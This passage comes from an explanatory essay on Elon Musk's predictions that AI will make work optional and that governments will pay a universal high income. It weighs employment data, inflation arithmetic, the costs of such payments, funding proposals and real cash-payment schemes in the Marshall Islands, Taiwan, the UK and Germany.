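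Slower hiring may also explain why there have been so few layoffs. The Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, a group co-founded by the former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo, estimate that the United States has 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million (4.5 percent) fewer than it would have if the 2005–2019 trend had continued. The researchers wrote that the missing workers are "not being hired in the first place" (quoted in Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

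The estimate depends heavily on the trend line. Companies hired unusually many office workers during the pandemic and then faced higher interest rates, and the researchers accept that both may have contributed to the gap. Their figures on job advertisements are more specific to AI. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of postings in the year to June 2026 was 3 to 8 percent below its 2021–2026 average, but the share hardly changed across the whole economy.

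Layoffs may still come, and Goldman Sachs believes they are delayed. This is plausible, because a company that needs fewer people can save money first by not replacing those who leave, which avoids severance pay and causes less anger. In past decades, employers cut many routine office and factory jobs during recessions and never restored them. A recession would therefore be a better test than the past three years of how many jobs AI has made unnecessary.

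### What low unemployment cannot settle

Even if every study had found no effect on employment, that would not refute Musk's London forecast. He was predicting what AI will be able to do at some unstated time, while the unemployment rate measures what employers are doing now. Employers may keep people in jobs that AI could do. For example, Jason Furman, a former chairman of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, estimated that about ten people with AI could handle much of the council's analytical work, but this will affect employment only if a president cuts the staff.

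The 10-to-20-year forecast is easier to test, but it can't be tested yet. If "optional" meant, for example, that only one adult in ten still worked in November 2045, the US employment-population ratio would have to fall by an average of 2.6 points a year from now on. It has fallen by 0.4 points a year since 2023, partly because the population is aging. The decline wouldn't have to be steady, and Musk could be right even without it, since people may keep working because they like it.

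Berger (2026), in *Thoughts on AI’s Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026*, is reasonably confident that AI won't cause mass unemployment on the scale of 2009–2013 for longer than that period lasted, though he expects painful changes within and between occupations. He argues that people who predict very rapid growth together with mass unemployment rarely explain what the extra output will be for. Workers without wages couldn't buy it, but the owners of the machines could buy mansions, rockets or more machines. The combination therefore isn't impossible, but most people would be unable to afford the abundant goods around them.

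Work is already optional for a retired teacher with a good pension, even without automation. If a robot can do a warehouse worker's job for $2 an hour, the worker's labor is no longer needed, but the worker still needs a wage. Without savings or a payment from someone else, the worker has to look for another job or accept much lower pay. Work can become optional for everyone only if machines produce enough and people who own no machines receive a share of the output.

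## The forecast that governments will pay everyone

In Dubai in February 2017, Musk said that "some kind of universal basic income is going to be necessary" and, a few sentences later, "I think we'll end up doing universal basic income." Between these statements, in a passage that BIEN quotes in full, he said that automation would bring abundance and that "almost everything will get very cheap." He has used both ideas ever since, although lower prices would reduce the payment people need.

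### From a prediction to a proposal

By November 2023 Musk was forecasting a universal high income instead of a basic one. "We won't have universal basic income," he told Rishi Sunak, as Fortune reported. On 17 April 2026 he moved from predicting a high income to recommending it, writing on X that a "universal HIGH INCOME", paid by federal checks, was "the best way to deal with unemployment caused by AI". He added that there would be no inflation because the output of AI and robots would grow much faster than the money supply.

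The post drew more than 32 million views within hours, according to The Washington Times (2026). In it, Musk gave no amount, start date or source of funds. When users asked how everyone could afford a penthouse, he replied that anyone who wanted one could have one, since output would be "several orders of magnitude higher" than today (eWeek's *Elon Musk Proposes ‘Universal High Income’ to Combat Rising AI Unemployment* (2026)). In June he still argued that it was better "to send money directly to the people from the Treasury" (American Bazaar (2026)).

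Musk had made much the same case a month before the April post, in a talk with Peter Diamandis, chair of the XPrize Foundation. The whole talk came out on 17 March as an episode of Diamandis's podcast *Moonshots*, and *Despite his new trillionaire status* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported on a clip that Diamandis posted in June. Musk described universal high income in the talk as "basically just issuing money to people". He also predicted that the economy would be more than ten times its present size in ten years and that money would "stop being relevant at some point".

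Government checks would be worthless if money were irrelevant, so Musk's forecasts that governments will pay everyone and that money will become irrelevant are compatible only if the checks come first and money fades away later. The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity* reports that he told the magazine's editor in July that money would be irrelevant within a decade. He expects work to become optional between 2035 and 2045. Those dates leave little time for the checks, because money could lose its purpose before most people have stopped earning it.

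His other numbers imply a later date. He told Diamandis that an economy a thousand times the size of today's would probably satisfy every want people can think of. At tenfold growth per decade, the economy would reach that size in 2056. In 2036 people would still want things they couldn't have, and society would still need a way to decide who gets them. Musk expects AI systems to count in power and mass instead of dollars, and he said in October that physical measures such as energy would replace currency. OpenAI's Sam Altman disagreed (BFM.ru's *Илон Маск* (2026)). Even if energy did replace currency, a unit that records who may use how much energy would be a kind of money.

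### Why Musk expects no inflation

The argument in the April post is a loose version of what economists call the equation of exchange:

money × velocity = prices × output

Velocity is the number of times the average dollar changes hands in a year. Both sides of the equation measure total spending, so it holds by definition. Suppose a village has $1,000 and each dollar changes hands five times a year. The villagers then spend $5,000 a year. If that buys 500 sacks of rice, each sack costs $10. Musk told Diamandis that deflation is "just the ratio" of output to the money supply, which is the same equation without velocity.

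In each of these cases the government raises the money supply by 20 percent:

| Output | Velocity | Calculation | Prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| +25% | unchanged | 1.20 ÷ 1.25 = 0.96 | down 4% |
| +3% | unchanged | 1.20 ÷ 1.03 = 1.165 | up 16.5% |
| +25% | +10% | 1.20 × 1.10 ÷ 1.25 = 1.056 | up 5.6% |

An economy that grows tenfold in ten years grows by about 26 percent a year, so the first row is close to Musk's forecast. In the United States, 3 percent is now good growth for a year. His arithmetic is therefore right if the economy grows as fast as he forecasts, but badly wrong at normal growth rates.

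Velocity is hard to predict. In 2020 the broad US money supply grew by about 25 percent, partly because of pandemic relief, yet inflation stayed below 2 percent because people saved much of the money. Inflation reached 9 percent in mid-2022, when people were spending again and supplies were short. A government that sent out checks and saw no inflation in the first year could easily conclude, wrongly, that the checks would not cause any.

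The timing of the checks is a bigger problem. Diamandis suggested to Musk that there would be "a lot of COVID like checks in the interim", before deflation begins, and Musk didn't object. If the government raised the money supply by 20 percent a year for three years while output grew by 3 percent a year, prices would rise by 58 percent. If the boom Musk forecasts then began and prices fell by 4 percent a year, they would take more than 11 years to return to their original level. People with savings or fixed pensions would be poorer for most of that time.

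Robots also can't produce more land. Pratyush Rai, who runs the software company Merlin AI, objected that people with high-income checks would all be "competing for the same houses, land, schools" (Fox Business' *Elon Musk backs ‘universal high income’ to combat AI job losses*). A family might spend $1,500 a month on rent and $2,500 on everything else. If robots halved the price of everything else, the family would have $1,250 to spare, but so would the other families who want the same home. In the worst case, they would bid the rent up to $2,750, and the landlord would get the whole gain. Robots could build taller blocks, and self-driving cars would make distant land more useful, so the real increase would probably be smaller. The penthouse is still a poor example, because each building has only one top floor.

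The Henry George School of Social Science's *What Would Henry George Say?* makes the same point about land but doesn't present it as a decisive objection to Musk's case for payments. George, a nineteenth-century economist, wanted to tax the value of land. Such a tax would recover some of the landlords' gain and could help pay for the payments Musk predicts.

Abundance has not lowered US prices overall so far. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reports that inflation was 3.7 percent in late 2026 and that hourly wages had risen 3.0 percent over the year. An hour's pay therefore bought about 0.7 percent less than a year earlier. This is only weak evidence against Musk's forecast, because he expects prices to fall after output takes off, and output has not taken off yet. Even if AI pushed prices down, the inflation rate might never show it clearly,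 because the Federal Reserve aims for 2 percent inflation and would try to push prices back up.

### What the checks would cost

Musk hasn't said how much a high income would be. A common figure in the basic income debate is $1,000 a month, which low-income Americans received in a study that Altman backed. That is about three quarters of the official poverty line for someone living alone. The table compares it with a much smaller payment that Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed and with $60,000 a year, roughly what a heavy-truck driver earns. The calculations are based on 350 million recipients and a US gross domestic product (GDP) of $32 trillion.

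| Payment per person | Annual cost | Share of GDP | Share if GDP were ten times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 a year | $0.35 trillion | 1% | 0.1% |
| $1,000 a month | $4.2 trillion | 13% | 1.3% |
| $60,000 a year | $21 trillion | 66% | 6.6% |

The federal budget was $6.8 trillion in early 2025 (Fortune (2025)) and has since passed $7 trillion, so the $1,000 monthly check would increase it by nearly 60 percent. The $60,000 payment would cost about three times the budget, which no government could raise from today's economy. In the tenfold economy that Musk predicts, a tax of under 7 percent of GDP would cover it. With that growth, the payments would probably be affordable, and most of the reason to fund them by creating money would disappear.

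These are gross costs, which overstate what people give up. A surgeon who receives $12,000 and pays $15,000 in extra tax adds $12,000 to the gross cost but contributes only $3,000 to other people's checks. Widerquist reports that a UBI just large enough to end official poverty would have a net cost of 2.67 percent of GDP, down from over 9 percent half a century ago. He calls Musk's claim about inflation possible but "wishful thinking", and expects that governments would have to tax wealthier people to keep total spending from rising too fast.

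Funding the payments with new money would cause much more inflation than funding them with taxes. The broad US money supply is roughly $23 trillion, so printing $4.2 trillion would increase it by 18 percent in the first year. If output grew by 3 percent and velocity stayed the same, prices would rise by about 15 percent. A tax mostly moves spending from one person to another and leaves the money supply alone, but someone has to agree to pay it.

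Musk told The Economist he was fine with paying "trillions in tax". His fortune was about $1.1 trillion when SpaceX shares began trading in June 2026. If the government had taken all of it that day and been able to sell the shares at full price, the money would have covered the $1,000 monthly checks for about three months. A lasting scheme needs a tax on recurring income. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has suggested taxing "relevant companies" or raising the capital gains tax if AI permanently reduces the demand for labor (Hogg (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI firms to Fund Universal Income*).

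The public could also own part of the companies. Sanders's American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, introduced in June 2026, would give the government half of every AI company with annual sales above $200 million. He values the fund at $7 trillion and expects a 5 percent dividend, or $350 billion a year, to pay each American $1,000. In *‘Make AI work for ordinary people’*, Munis (2026) points out that some of the most valuable AI companies make no profit, so they might have no dividend to pay. Altman, who once advocated a UBI, now prefers collective ownership too, but he told Sanders he couldn't support a 50 percent stake.

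Both routes depend on politics. Vinod Khosla, an investor at least as enthusiastic about AI as Musk, wrote that money won't matter in 2036 "only if the politics permits this great abundance" (Lichtenberg (2026), in *Elon Musk’s vision of a post-money future got mocked*). Ioana Marinescu worries that the people who gain from AI will refuse to share once they know they have won. That is a reason to agree on the tax early, while nobody is sure who will gain.

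### Objections to the April proposal

Sanjeev Sanyal, a former adviser to India's finance ministry, wrote that Musk's scheme "will bankrupt any government that attempts it". He argued that Musk wrongly assumes a fixed number of jobs and a fixed set of things people want. People today already have more than the richest person in 1800 could have imagined, he wrote, yet there are still jobs and inflation (Business Today (2026)).

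Sanyal is probably right about wants, and Musk's talk of saturating them is the weakest part of his case. But new wants create jobs for people only if people can meet them more cheaply than machines, and Musk denies that they can. The comparison with 1800 doesn't settle the question of inflation either. Prices rose over those two centuries because money grew faster than output. They fell when output grew faster than money, as in the United States from the 1870s to the mid-1890s. A government that borrows in its own currency can always issue more of it, so inflation is a more likely danger than bankruptcy, and its severity depends on the size of the checks.

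Sridhar Vembu, co-founder of the Indian software company Zoho, thinks the checks would be unnecessary. He argues that if machines produce so much, competition will bring prices down by itself, and governments need only enforce their anti-monopoly laws and perhaps reconsider copyright. He also expects people to keep working as farmers, teachers, nurses and priests, because "we don't care for robots to care for our babies" (Business Today's *AI impact* (2026)). Competition would help and costs taxpayers nothing, but people with no income can't buy even cheap goods. Vembu's plan works only if there are enough of the jobs he lists and they pay enough.

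*Elon Musk's Mistaken Call for a 'Universal High Income'*, published in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, argues that AI won't cause mass unemployment but government checks might, because people who receive unconditional cash work less. It says displaced workers would stay at home when they should be looking for new jobs.

Studies of cash payments support a mild version of this. Mureithi (2026), in *Universal Basic Income Is Coming. AI Forced the Conversation*, cites Stockton, California, which paid 125 residents $500 a month, and Alaska, which pays residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund, as evidence that such payments don't discourage work. In Altman's study, which paid more, recipients worked a little over an hour less per week than the comparison group, and most kept their jobs. But few people would give up a career for a payment that ends after three years, and none of these schemes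 paid close to a high income. A permanent $60,000 a year would surely lead many more people to quit, so Reason's objection is a good argument against paying Musk's checks now.

The objection that such payments discourage work loses force as human labor loses value. The economists Anton Korinek and Megan Juelfs studied that case in *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work* (2022). In their model, a growing share of income goes to the owners of machines while wages fall. The best policy is to phase out work gradually, starting with people who produce little and dislike their jobs, because they gain the most from leisure and the economy loses the least when they stop. People then need income from widely shared ownership of capital or from government benefits. Korinek and Juelfs would still encourage work for a time if it has advantages that workers don't take into account, such as social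 ties or political stability.

On this view, whether working less is harmful depends on what the work is worth. US unemployment is 4 percent, so employers evidently still find most people's work worth paying for. A payment that starts small and rises as wages fall as a share of national income would fit the model better than a high income all at once.

### What governments have done

One country, the Marshall Islands in the Pacific, has adopted something close to a UBI since Musk's Dubai speech, but not because of automation. The scheme, called Enra, launched on 26 November 2025 with a first quarterly payment of $201.92 to every citizen living there (Johnson, in *Marshall Islands abuzz over ‘UBI’*). About 33,000 people had enrolled by then, according to Marshall Islands Journal's *Enrā week in RMI*. The money comes from a trust fund that the United States set up under a treaty, not local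 taxes. The Lowy Institute says the country has few formal jobs and that many people leave for the United States and elsewhere.

Enra's payments are regular, unconditional and universal, but they come to only about $800 a year, or $2.19 a day, which is too little for a UBI that covers basic needs. One recipient told the broadcaster RNZ that a boiled egg now costs a dollar (RNZ's *Marshall Islands launches first universal basic income scheme to stop outward migration*). Taiwan has also paid everyone, but in one-off payments of NT$6,000 in 2023 and NT$10,000 (a little over $300) in 2025. Its government cited US tariffs and economic uncertainty as the reasons for the second payment, and lawmakers proposed a third in 2026 because of inflation (Prochazka (2026), in *Taiwan is considering more universal cash. It should be permanent*).

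Musk's 2017 forecast gave no date, so it hasn't failed, but after nearly ten years no country has fulfilled it. Politicians now discuss basic income as a response to AI, which few in office did in 2017. In early 2026 Jason Stockwood, the British investment minister, said the country might need "some sort of" UBI, as well as retraining, to "soft-land those industries that go away". UBI wasn't official policy, but he said people in government were "definitely talking about it" (The Guardian's *Universal basic income could be used to soften hit from AI*). A payment made only to workers in failing industries would not be universal. In November the government backed a review of benefits for young people by the former minister Alan Milburn. His proposed income floor is still means-tested, as Lee Seng Kiat noted for BIEN.

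On 2 November 2026 a journalist asked German Chancellor Friedrich Merz whether AI would make a basic income necessary. His conservative party usually says no, but Merz said that although he saw many drawbacks, AI would change work so fundamentally that Germany would have to think about such questions in the coming years (Walsroder Zeitung's *KI frisst Arbeitsplätze* (2026)). His digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, has gone further and suggested that an unconditional basic income could cushion the disruption.

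The official German job forecast is much milder than Musk's. Andrea Nahles, who heads the Federal Employment Agency, expects AI to eliminate about 800,000 jobs over 15 years and create a similar number (Mureithi 2026, in *AI, the Future of Work*). The lost jobs are less than 2 percent of German jobs, and losses on that scale would justify retraining well before a universal income. In the United States, Sanders had no cosponsors when he introduced his bill, and its $1,000 a year would replace about six days of a truck driver's pay.
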